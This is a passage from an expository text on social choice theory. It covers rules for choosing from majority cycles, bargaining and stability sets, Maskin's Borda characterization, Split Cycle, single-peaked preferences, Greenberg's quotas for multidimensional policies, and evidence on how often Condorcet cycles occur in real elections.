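The quota in the last row is the number of voters who must choose an option for the group to choose it. It can be at most the number of voters divided by the number of options, rounded up. Every voter chooses at least one option, so some option always reaches that level, but a higher quota could leave the group with no chosen option. With 50 voters and four options, the highest quota is 13, the same count that guaranteed a nonempty core without majority dissatisfaction. If the group must also satisfy contraction consistency, the quota can't rise when the agenda shrinks. With a quota of 13 on four options, at least 38 voters must then reject an option to exclude it from the group's choice on a pair.

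These results depend heavily on the stronger independence condition. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a, and the group drops an option only if both voters prefer the same alternative to it. The group keeps b. If the second voter switches to c, a, b, both voters prefer a to b, so the group drops b. Neither voter would have chosen b from the three options before or after the switch, so Kretz and Puppe's condition forbids this change in the group's choice, though Arrow's allows it. Their theorem therefore rules out even the Pareto extension rule, the standard example of an oligarchy with equal power.

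By contrast, Sandroni and Sandroni (2021), in *A Comment on Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, find that a group can combine choice functions under almost any consistency condition weaker than the one equivalent to choosing by a ranking. Their independence condition is much weaker, and Kretz and Puppe consider the resulting rules unattractive because these rules are still almost dictatorial.

### Choosing from a majority cycle

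A group that decides pairs by majority vote has to give up contraction consistency, because whatever it chooses from Condorcet's cycle loses a vote against one of the other options. Several rules violate this condition and select a set of reasonable candidates from the cycle. They differ in which other conditions they satisfy.

Let three voters rank four options:

- Voter 1: a, b, c, d
- Voter 2: d, a, b, c
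- Voter 3: b, c, d, a

Option a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. Every option loses to another, so the core is empty.

The *top cycle* is the smallest nonempty set whose members all beat everything outside it. Here it contains all four options, because a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. It includes c even though all three voters prefer b to c.

The *uncovered set* removes such options. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. Here b covers c, because b beats both c and d, and c beats only d. Nothing covers a, b or d, so the uncovered set is {a, b, d}. If every voter ranks x below y, then y covers x, because any majority that prefers x to a third option also prefers y to that option.

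The *Banks set*, named after Jeffrey Banks, is found by starting with any option and repeatedly adding one that beats all those already collected. When no such option remains, the last one added belongs to the set. The sequence d then b ends with b, because no option beats both. Similarly, b then a ends with a, and a then d ends with d. No sequence ends with c, because c beats only d, and b beats both c and d. The Banks set is therefore {a, b, d} too.

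Adding an option e that beats only b changes the uncovered set. (David McGarvey showed in 1953 that any pattern of majority victories can arise from some profile of rankings.) Option b no longer covers c, because c beats e and b does not. Option a covers e, so the uncovered set becomes {a, b, c, d}. Removing e then takes c out of the uncovered set, even though e was not in it. The uncovered set therefore violates what Horan and colleagues call Nash independence, the requirement that removing unchosen options leaves the choice unchanged. The Banks set changes in the same way.

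Both the top cycle and the uncovered set satisfy expansion consistency. With an odd number of voters and no indifference, an option is in the top cycle if a chain of victories leads from it to every other option, and in the uncovered set if a chain of at most two victories does. Expansion consistency holds because chains that exist on either of two agendas still exist when the agendas are combined.

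The Banks set can violate expansion consistency, as an example with seven options shows. Let x beat y₁, y₂ and y₃, which form a cycle among themselves, and lose to z₁, z₂ and z₃. Each y beats the z with the same number and loses to the other two. On the agenda {x, y₁, z₁} the three options form a cycle, so all are in the Banks set, and the same holds for {x, y₂, z₂} and {x, y₃, z₃}. But on the agenda of all seven options, a sequence ending with x can contain at most two of the ys, and some z beats both of them and x, so the sequence can be extended and x is not in the Banks set.

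*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) replaces contraction and expansion with versions that treat the chosen options as a set. The new version of contraction is Nash independence. The paper shows that some majority-based rules satisfy both new conditions, along with the other conditions usual in Arrow-type theorems. One of these rules selects the essential set, which is based on a game in which two players each name an option and the player whose option beats the other's wins. It contains every option that a player might name under some optimal random strategy. In the example, the optimal strategy is to name a, b and d with equal probability, whether or not e is available.

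| Rule | Choice from a, b, c, d | Choice after adding e | Expansion consistency | Nash independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | All four | All five | Yes | Yes |
| Uncovered set | a, b, d | a, b, c, d | Yes | No |
| Banks set | a, b, d | a, b, c, d | No | No |
| Essential set | a, b, d | a, b, d | No | Yes |

The top cycle looks best in the last two columns because it excludes very little. The essential set is smaller, but it can't satisfy every natural condition. Horan and colleagues look for a rule that treats voters alike and options alike, satisfies Nash independence, and breaks a tie when one voter moves one of the tied options above another. When voters have strict rankings and some option beats all others by majority, the only rule that meets essentially these conditions is to choose that option. On most larger sets of profiles, no rule meets them. For instance, in a large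 Condorcet cycle where every option that wins a pairwise vote does so by many votes, one voter's switch reverses no majority, so any rule based only on which options beat which leaves the tie in place.

### Stability against the next move

After a majority replaces x with y, another majority may replace y. In 1980 Ariel Rubinstein used this possibility to define the *stability set*. A winning coalition that prefers y to x has a reason to hesitate if some option that beats y would leave one of its members worse off than x would. An option belongs to the stability set if every coalition that could replace it has such a reason.

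In Condorcet's three-voter profile, all three options belong to the stability set. For example, voters 2 and 3 can replace A with C, but then B can replace C, and voter 3 prefers A to B. In the four-option example, c is excluded because voters 1 and 2 can replace it with b without risk, since only a beats b and both voters prefer a to c. The stability set is {a, b, d}.

With strict rankings and a proper game, the stability set is nonempty for any finite number of options. If it were empty, some options x₁, …, xₖ would form a cycle in which each could safely be replaced by the next, and xₖ by x₁. So x₁ beats xₖ. Since replacing xₖ₋₁ with xₖ is safe, no member of the coalition that does so can prefer xₖ₋₁ to x₁. Rankings are strict, so they all prefer x₁, and x₁ beats xₖ₋₁. Repeating this step shows that x₁ beats x₂. But x₂ also beats x₁, which is impossible in a proper game. The proof doesn't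 work if voters can be indifferent, because some coalition members may then be indifferent between x₁ and the option they replace.

Bargaining sets apply a similar idea to the benefits that voters receive. *Bargaining Sets of Voting Games* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 2004) studies two of them under majority rule with strict rankings. Both start from a division of benefits that some option makes possible and no alternative improves for everyone. A coalition can object by proposing an option that benefits its members, and another coalition can answer with a counter-objection. In the version by Robert Aumann, Morton Davis and Michael Maschler, one voter objects against another, and the answering coalition must include the second voter but not the first. Andreu Mas-Colell's version allows any other coalition to answer.

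| Bargaining set | Always nonempty with | Can be empty with |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Davis–Maschler | Three options | Four or more |
| Mas-Colell | Up to five options | Six or more |

These limits are higher than the core's, which is usually two options under majority rule, but the solutions are harder to use. Suppose each voter in Condorcet's cycle values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0. Choosing A gives 2 units to voter 1, none to voter 2 and 1 to voter 3. Voters 2 and 3 can object with C, which gives them 1 and 2. Voters 1 and 2 could answer with B, which gives voter 2 more than C does but gives voter 1 only 1 unit, less than the 2 from A. If voter 1 gives up one unit in advance, B leaves voter 1 no worse off, so the objection fails. The group can therefore settle on A in the Mas-Colell sense only if voter 1 gives up part of the benefit.

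The Aumann–Davis–Maschler set is even less helpful here. Its only member gives every voter zero, and as Peleg and Sudhölter remark, it offers no hint about which option to choose.

Emptiness is less of a problem in large electorates. In a simple probabilistic model with a fixed number of options, the probability that the Aumann–Davis–Maschler set is nonempty approaches one as the number of voters grows. The Mas-Colell set is always nonempty if the electorate consists of at least n + 2 identical copies of a group of n voters.

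### Maskin's modified independence

Another response to cycles is to let third options influence a comparison, but only in limited ways. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that independence has one good purpose, which is to prevent vote splitting. He gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

- 40% of voters: Trump, Kasich, Rubio
- 25% of voters: Rubio, Kasich, Trump
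- 35% of voters: Kasich, Trump, Rubio

If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win with 60%. This reversal violates independence, because no voter has changed how they rank Trump against Kasich.

Maskin thinks independence forbids too much, because a third option can also indicate how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. His modified condition requires the group to rank x and y the same way in two profiles only if each voter compares them the same way in both and places the same number of options between them. This still rules out the reversal above, because Rubio's supporters never put Rubio between the other two.

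The Borda count satisfies the condition, because a voter's contribution to the difference between the scores of x and y depends only on how the voter orders x and y and how many options the voter ranks between them. Maskin proves that it is the only continuous rule that satisfies the condition along with five others. The rule must accept every profile of strict rankings, treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and respond positively to support. If separate groups of voters all produce the same strict ranking, the rule must also put that ranking's top option first when the groups vote together. The theorem assumes a continuum of voters, so the collective ranking depends on the share of voters with each ranking.

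Part of the proof uses Condorcet's three rankings, xyz, yzx and zxy. If a third of the voters hold each ranking, equal treatment makes x and y tie, because ranking x above y would also require ranking y above z and z above x, which is a cycle. Two thirds of the voters put x directly above y, and the other third put y above x with z between them. By modified independence, x and y must tie whenever the voters split this way, regardless of how many of the two thirds hold xyz and how many hold zxy. By positive responsiveness, x then ranks above y exactly when more than two thirds of the voters prefer x to y. The Borda count gives the same result because one voter who puts y two places above x cancels two voters who put x one place above y.

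The combined-electorate test is necessary for the theorem. Gabriel Gendler found a different rule for three options that satisfies all the other conditions.

Maskin's numbers also show the main weakness of this approach. Suppose 45% of voters rank x, y, z and 55% rank y, x, z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, y beats x by 255 points to 245 per hundred voters. If the first group changes its ranking to x, z, y, the score for y falls to 210 and x wins, although 55% of voters still rank y first.

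Maskin interprets the change as evidence that the first group now prefers x to y more strongly. He assumes symmetry, meaning that an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the options, and proves that the expected gap between two options is then larger when a third lies between them. The assumption is reasonable when a group adopts a rule long before using it. But voters who have learned that burying y helps x could cast the same ballots.

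They could also result from a nomination. In the second profile, every voter ranks z immediately below x. Without z, y wins by 55% to 45%, so supporters of x can reverse the result by nominating z, a slightly worse version of x. Modified independence stops a similar candidate from taking first places away from x, but it allows such a candidate to add to x's lead over y.

### Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit's Split Cycle compares options by majority and lets third options affect a comparison only when they create a cycle. In each majority cycle, it discards the victory with the smallest margin, or all of them if several are equally small. A victory that isn't discarded in any cycle counts as a defeat, and the rule chooses the undefeated options. Defeats can't form a cycle because at least one victory in every cycle is discarded, so a finite agenda always has an undefeated option.

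In the four-option example, b beats c by three votes to none, and every other victory is two to one. Each two-to-one victory belongs to a cycle in which no margin is smaller, so only b's victory over c counts. The rule therefore chooses a, b and d.

Split Cycle satisfies expansion consistency. Suppose x is undefeated on two agendas. Any majority victory over x in either agenda is a weakest link in some cycle in that agenda. That cycle still exists when the agendas are combined, so x remains undefeated. In particular, if x wins without a candidate w and w doesn't beat x by majority, x still wins after w enters. Vote splitting therefore can't hurt x the way it hurt Kasich.

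In 2021 Holliday and Pacuit characterized Split Cycle using a weaker version of independence, under which new options can cancel a defeat only by creating cycles. Among the rules that satisfy this condition and five more common ones, Split Cycle recognizes the most defeats.

Its main drawback is that it can leave several winners even when all the margins differ. Suppose the majority victories among four options have these margins:

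- x beats y by 1 vote and u by 5.
- y beats u by 9 votes and v by 11.
- u beats v by 7 votes.
- v beats x by 3 votes.

The victory of v over x is the weakest in the cycle of x, u and v, and the victory of x over y is the weakest in the cycle of x, y, u and v. Split Cycle discards both victories, so x and y are undefeated. If the defeated options u and v are removed, x beats y and becomes the only winner. The rule therefore violates both Nash independence and contraction consistency.

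Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs method avoids the tie. As Maskin describes it, the method accepts majority victories from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts every victory except v's over x, so x wins alone. But x's victory over y was the narrowest, and under Split Cycle the same ballots produce a tie between x and y, which the group must break by some other means.

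## Restricting the preferences: single-peakedness, policy spaces and the observed frequency of cycles

The failures described so far all depend on particular profiles. Under a proper majority-type rule, any two winning coalitions share a member. So if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, one voter must rank the options ABC, another BCA and a third CAB. If one of these three rankings never occurs, neither does this cycle. A group that knows something about its members' preferences may therefore be able to use a rule that fails Nakamura's test.

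### Single-peaked preferences

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied options that lie along a line, such as budgets from small to large or candidates from left to right. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has one favourite point and likes options less moving away from this peak in either direction. The order of the options along the line must be the same for all voters, though their peaks may differ.

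*If the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, the median voter's peak beats every other option by majority.*

Suppose five committee members have peaks at budgets of 20, 30, 40, 70 and 90. The median is 40. The members with peaks at 20, 30 and 40 all prefer 40 to any larger budget, because a larger budget is further above their peaks. Similarly, the members with peaks at 40, 70 and 90 all prefer 40 to any smaller budget. In general, with 2k + 1 voters, the median voter and the k voters on one side form a majority that prefers the median peak to any option on the other side.

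Majority rule then also ranks all the options, at least if no voter is indifferent between any two. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so if majority rule failed to rank the options, some three of them would form a cycle. But preferences over those three are still single-peaked, so one beats the other two and there is no cycle.

Single-peakedness excludes most rankings when there are many options. A voter's worst option must lie at one end of the line, the next worst at one end of what remains, and so on. Each step has two possibilities until one option is left, so m options have 2ᵐ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings. That is four out of six for three options, but only 512 out of 3,628,800 for ten.

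With an even number of voters, the group can lose the ranking but keep an unbeaten option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two voters, who have the same rankings as in the earlier example of unanimity:

- Voter 1: C, A, B
- Voter 2: B, C, A

Both are single-peaked if the options lie in the order B, C, A. As before, C beats A and B ties with both, so the group has no ranking, but B and C are unbeaten.

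Adding a "phantom" voter, as Hervé Moulin did in 1980, restores the ranking. The phantom is a fixed single-peaked ballot that makes the total number of ballots odd. If the phantom ranks B, C, A, the group does too. The phantom can't override a unanimous preference, but with only two real voters it decides every pair on which they disagree.

Single-peakedness also guarantees a nonempty core under rules that require more than a majority. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, shows that under any proper quota rule requiring q of n votes, the core runs between the peaks of two pivotal voters, the qth from the left and the qth from the right. If the five committee members need four votes, every budget from 30 to 70 is unbeaten. A higher quota makes the core wider and the status quo harder to change.

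### Weaker restrictions on the rankings

What single-peakedness excludes, among any three options, is that voters rank the middle one last. In 1966 Amartya Sen showed that other exclusions work as well. A profile is *value-restricted* if, for any three options, there is one that no voter puts in some particular position, whether best, middle or worst. (Voters who are indifferent among all three don't count.)

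If preferences are value-restricted and no voter is indifferent between options, the "beats" relation is transitive under every proper majority-type rule. Suppose instead that x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. The two winning coalitions share a member, who ranks x, y, z. The members of the coalition that prefers x to y can't all prefer x to z, since x would then beat z, so one of them ranks z, x, y. By the same reasoning, a member of the coalition that prefers y to z ranks y, z, x. Each option is best for one of these three voters, in the middle for another and worst for the third, which value restriction forbids.

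Strict group preference is therefore transitive. If the game is also strong, there are no ties and the group has a full ranking. The earlier committee, whose chair has two votes, can produce a cycle when preferences are unrestricted, but it ranks all the options when they are value-restricted.

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson had already found a looser version of Black's condition in 1961. They required only that among any three options there is one that no voter ranks strictly below both of the others. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, counts 13 possible rankings of three options, ties included, of which Black's condition allows eight and Dummett and Farquharson's allows ten. The two additional rankings are politically plausible, since they belong to voters who support one end of the spectrum and think the centre and the other end equally bad.

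Dummett and Farquharson proved that some option is always unbeaten under majority rule, with one designated voter breaking ties. In *The core of a simple game with ordinal preferences*, Nakamura (1975) extended the result to every proper simple game with a much simpler proof, four years before his theorem on the number of options. On a finite agenda, a rule that meets the 1975 condition does not need a Nakamura number above 3, the minimum that properness implies.

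But the condition doesn't secure transitivity. Let three voters decide by majority:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B first, with A and C tied below it
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Nobody ranks A strictly below both B and C. A beats B and B beats C, but A ties with C. A is unbeaten, but the group's strict preference isn't transitive, so the group has no ranking.

The result also depends on how the rule treats indifferent voters. Suppose three voters rank A above B and B above C, two put C first and tie A with B, and two tie B with C and put A last. Nobody ranks B strictly below both of the others. If the rule counts only voters who prefer one option in a pair to the other, A beats B by three to two, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by four to three. If an option needs four of the seven votes to win, only C's victory over A remains, and B and C are unbeaten.

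| Preferences | Rule | What the group is sure to have |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked or value-restricted, no indifference | Proper and strong, such as majority with an odd number of voters | A full ranking |
| Single-peaked or value-restricted, no indifference | Any proper majority-type rule | Transitive strict preference |
| Dummett and Farquharson's condition | Any proper majority-type rule | An unbeaten option on every finite agenda |
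| Dummett and Farquharson's condition | Majority among voters with a preference | Neither |

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, consider five conditions on voting rules, including independence and equal treatment of voters and of options. They prove that majority rule meets all five on a larger class of restricted domains than essentially any other rule.

### Policies with several issues

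The usual model treats a policy as a point in a space with one dimension per issue. A budget has one dimension, while a policy that sets both a tax rate and a level of defence spending has two. Voters who agree on how to arrange the options for each issue along a line may not agree on how to arrange the combinations along a single line.

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found which quotas guarantee a maximal element in such a space. The result assumes that the set of policies is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (without holes or dents). It also assumes that each voter's preferences are continuous and convex, where convex means that a voter who prefers two policies to x also prefers every compromise between them to x.

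*With m issues and n voters, a quota of q leaves some policy unbeaten on every such profile if and only if q is greater than nm/(m + 1).*

Greenberg's condition, that q is greater than nm/(m + 1), holds exactly when m is at most the Nakamura number minus 2. For a quota rule, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up. If q is greater than nm/(m + 1), then n − q is less than n/(m + 1), so n/(n − q) is greater than m + 1. Since m + 1 is a whole number, rounding up gives at least m + 2. Each step also works in reverse. According to Freixas and Kurz, Norman Schofield's 1984 work relates the Nakamura number to the dimension of the policy space for simple games in general.

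| Votes needed | Must exceed with one issue | Must exceed with two issues | Nakamura number | Issues it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 | 50 | 66.7 | 3 | 1 |
| 66 of 99 | 49.5 | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| 67 of 100 | 50 | 66.7 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 2 |

Majority rule guarantees a maximal element with one issue but usually not with two. A two-thirds rule guarantees one with two issues only if the quota is strictly more than two thirds, so a quota of 66 votes out of 99 is one vote too low. The exception for four voters appears again in the last row.

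The limit is easiest to explain when each voter has an ideal point and prefers the policy closer to it. If q is at most nm/(m + 1), the voters can be divided into m + 1 groups with at most n − q members each. With two issues, the three groups' ideal points can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Any two groups together have at least q votes. If a policy is not on the line through their two corners, both groups prefer the point on that line nearest to the policy. No policy lies on all three lines, so every policy loses to another.

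When q is above the limit, the centrepoint theorem from geometry guarantees an unbeaten policy for voters of this kind. For any n ideal points in m dimensions, there is a point x such that every closed half-space containing x contains at least n/(m + 1) of them. Voters who prefer a policy y to x have ideal points strictly on y's side of the boundary midway between x and y. At least n/(m + 1) ideal points lie on the boundary or on x's side, so y gets at most nm/(m + 1) votes, too few to beat x.

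### What happens when the quota is too low

Greenberg's condition concerns when a majority core is guaranteed to exist, so one may still exist with two issues, but only for special profiles. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when the number of voters is odd and their ideal points are all different, an unbeaten policy must be some voter's ideal point, and the other voters must pair off so that the two ideal points in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it.

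Five voters with ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) meet this condition. No policy beats (0, 0), because no other policy is better for both voters in an opposite pair. If the voter at (0, 1) moves slightly, to (0.1, 1), then that voter and the ones at (0, −1) and (1, 0) all prefer some policy a little to the right of (0, 0) and very slightly below it, so (0, 0) loses. No other voter's ideal point has the required symmetry, so the core is empty.

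Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when the majority core is empty and voters prefer closer policies, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Three voters with ideal points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10) show how this happens:

| Vote | Current policy | Proposal that beats it | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3) | (3, −2.9) | Voters 1 and 2 |
| 2 | (3, −2.9) | (−2.9, −2.9) | Voters 1 and 3 |
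| 3 | (−2.9, −2.9) | (12.8, 12.8) | Voters 2 and 3 |

All three voters are now worse off than at the start. Voter 1 is about 18 units from the current policy instead of about 4, and voters 2 and 3 are about 13 units away instead of about 8.

Each proposal is almost the mirror image of the current policy across the line joining two voters' ideal points. An exact mirror image would leave those two voters indifferent, so a proposal slightly short of it wins their votes. Six exact reflections, going through the three lines twice, would move any policy by 20 units in both dimensions. By repeating the process, the agenda setter can move the policy as far away as they like. Once it is far enough away, all three voters prefer the policy the agenda setter wanted from the start, and it wins the last vote unanimously.

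Miller suggests that majority rule with several issues may be less chaotic than usually described. McKelvey's sequence requires someone who controls every proposal and voters who never look ahead. In the example, voters 1 and 2 could have prevented the sequence by rejecting the first proposal.

### The 64 percent rule

Greenberg's quotas become very high when there are many issues. With ten issues, the quota must exceed ten elevenths of the votes, or about 91%. It has to be this high to cover the worst possible profile, in which voters form separate clusters like the groups at the corners of the triangle. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 that without such clusters, a much lower quota is enough for any number of issues.

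Caplin and Nalebuff first assumed that voters prefer policies closer to their ideal points and that the electorate is large enough to treat as a continuous distribution. They also required the ideal points to cover a convex region with a concave density, meaning that the density halfway between two positions is at least the average of the densities at those positions. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) weakened these assumptions enough to include the normal distribution, and proved that the mean voter's favourite policy is unbeaten when a proposal needs 64% of the votes to defeat it.

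The figure comes from how unequally a line through the mean ideal point, or a flat boundary in more dimensions, can divide the electorate. If ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region with m issues, the larger side contains at most 1 − (m/(m + 1))ᵐ of the voters. This maximum is 1/2 for one issue, 5/9 for two and 37/64 for three. As the number of issues grows, it approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, without reaching it.

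The argument is open to challenge in its assumption about density. A polarized electorate with two or three separate camps violates this assumption, and such a group can rely only on Greenberg's higher quotas.

### How often cycles should occur in theory

Many calculations assume *impartial culture*, meaning that each voter independently picks a strict ranking at random, with all strict rankings equally likely. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a majority cycle, so the probability of a cycle is about 5.6%.

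For large electorates, *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a formula for the probability that some option beats all the others by majority. The formula depends on how far an option's results against different rivals go together. With three options, a random voter puts A above both B and C or below both two thirds of the time, which gives a correlation of 1/3 between A's two margins. The formula leads to these values:

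| Options | Probability that no option beats all the others |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 10 | 48.9% |

If the number of voters is fixed and odd, the chance of a majority winner falls towards zero as the number of options grows. According to *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025), Robert May and Lisa Sauermann found how fast it falls. With three voters, quadrupling an already large number of options roughly halves the chance.

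*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) determines the lowest possible probability of a majority winner and shows that it can be much smaller than under impartial culture, which some researchers had suggested was the worst case. For example, if voters choose at random among Condorcet's three rankings, a large electorate almost always produces a cycle.

### How often they occur in real ballots

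The largest recent count is by Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, who examined ranked ballots from three countries:

| Elections | Number | With a majority winner | Share | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 | 99.6% | 5 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.7% | 7 |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 328 | 100% | 6 |

Of the 1,936 elections, 1,920 (99.2%) had a candidate who beat every other. Under impartial culture, about a quarter of elections with five candidates would have no such candidate.

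Both American exceptions were cycles. In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. About 10,000 people voted, and eight of them could have ended the cycle by moving Arab above Worlobah. In a 2022 election for the Oakland school board, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

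Both elections used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Worlobah won in Minneapolis and Hutchinson won in Oakland. A cycle in the West Garioch ward of Aberdeenshire, Scotland, in 2022 did not affect the result, because the ward had three seats and all three candidates in the cycle won one.

Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 73.6% had a majority winner. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Exact ties are common with so few ballots, and a tie stops an option from beating all the others. The remaining 26.4% is therefore not the frequency of cycles, and some of those polls may have had an unbeaten option.

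Ballots are also an incomplete record of preferences. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, note that voters in real elections often rank only some of the candidates. A voter who ranks one candidate doesn't reveal how they would rank the others, so a count of pairwise victories may miss a cycle that exists in the complete rankings or find one that doesn't.

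### Why theory and observation differ

Under impartial culture, every pairwise contest is even on average, so chance alone decides the winner. In a large electorate, even a small general preference for one candidate over another almost always decides the contest. A cycle is then likely only if these general preferences form a cycle. If all the contests are nearly tied, however, cycles are more common than under impartial culture. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that the probability of no majority winner then approaches 25% for three options and 50% for four.

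Voters also tend to see candidates along similar lines. In *Partial single peakedness*, Feld and Grofman describe Richard Niemi's 1969 simulations, in which only some voters had single-peaked preferences along a common line. A majority winner was more likely when the share of such voters was larger. For any fixed share, a transitive majority preference became more likely as the electorate grew. An electorate can therefore avoid most cycles without meeting Black's condition exactly. Deliberation may help, since Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that it sometimes moves a group's preferences closer to single-peakedness.

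The number of serious candidates also affects how often cycles occur. A cycle requires three candidates who can each beat one of the others, and most elections have only two strong candidates. *The Australian Vote* (2025) points out that genuine three-way contests are much rarer in real elections than in the usual models.

The same paper shows that an election is close to a cycle whenever instant-runoff voting fails to elect a majority winner, in the sense that some change to the lower rankings alone would produce a cycle at the top. Todd and Volić describe two such failures, in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and in Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022. In Alaska, Nick Begich beat each of the other two candidates head to head but was eliminated first because he had the fewest first places.

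In artificial elections, the existence of a majority winner also depends heavily on how the preferences are generated. In *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025), 264 of 480 generated elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters had a majority winner. Single-peaked preferences guarantee one when the number of voters is odd. Under some other models, whether a winner existed depended strongly on the parameters.

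### Agenda-setters and guarantees

These counts come from elections with a fixed list of candidates. In a committee or legislature, members can add proposals, and someone who is about to lose has a reason to look for one that creates a cycle. Suppose A beats B by majority, and a supporter of B introduces C, which beats A but loses to B. If the group votes on A against C first, C wins, and B then defeats C. The preferences were not unusual before C appeared, and a record of past votes between A and B would contain no cycle.

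Cycles are unavoidable on some agendas. Suppose n people divide a fixed sum and each cares only about their own share. Under any quota below n, every division loses to another, because someone has a positive share and the other n − 1 can take it and split it among themselves. Greenberg's condition also requires unanimity here. The shares must add up to the total, so a division among n people has n − 1 dimensions, and the quota must exceed n(n − 1)/n = n − 1. We therefore can't infer from Scottish council elections that cycles will be rare in a legislature that spends much of its time dividing money.

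An agenda-setter can also have power without any cycle. In the committee with peaks at 20, 30, 40, 70 and 90, suppose the current budget is 70, members prefer budgets closer to their peaks, and only the chair can make a proposal. The median member, whose peak is 40, will accept any budget less than 30 units from that peak. A chair who wants deep cuts can propose 11, and the members with peaks at 20, 30 and 40 will vote for it. If anyone could make a counterproposal, 40 would win. Single-peakedness makes the majority preference consistent, but it doesn't ensure that the option the majority prefers is put to a vote.

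The theorems of Arrow and Nakamura cover every profile a rule might face, however rare, so observed frequencies of cycles do not contradict them. The frequencies can help a group decide how much to give up for a guarantee against cycles. For a town that elects one councillor from five candidates, a failure in roughly one election in a hundred may matter less than the deadlock that a quota above four fifths would cause. For partners dividing a company's assets, the possibility of a cycle is a reason to agree on the division, or on a veto, before voting starts.
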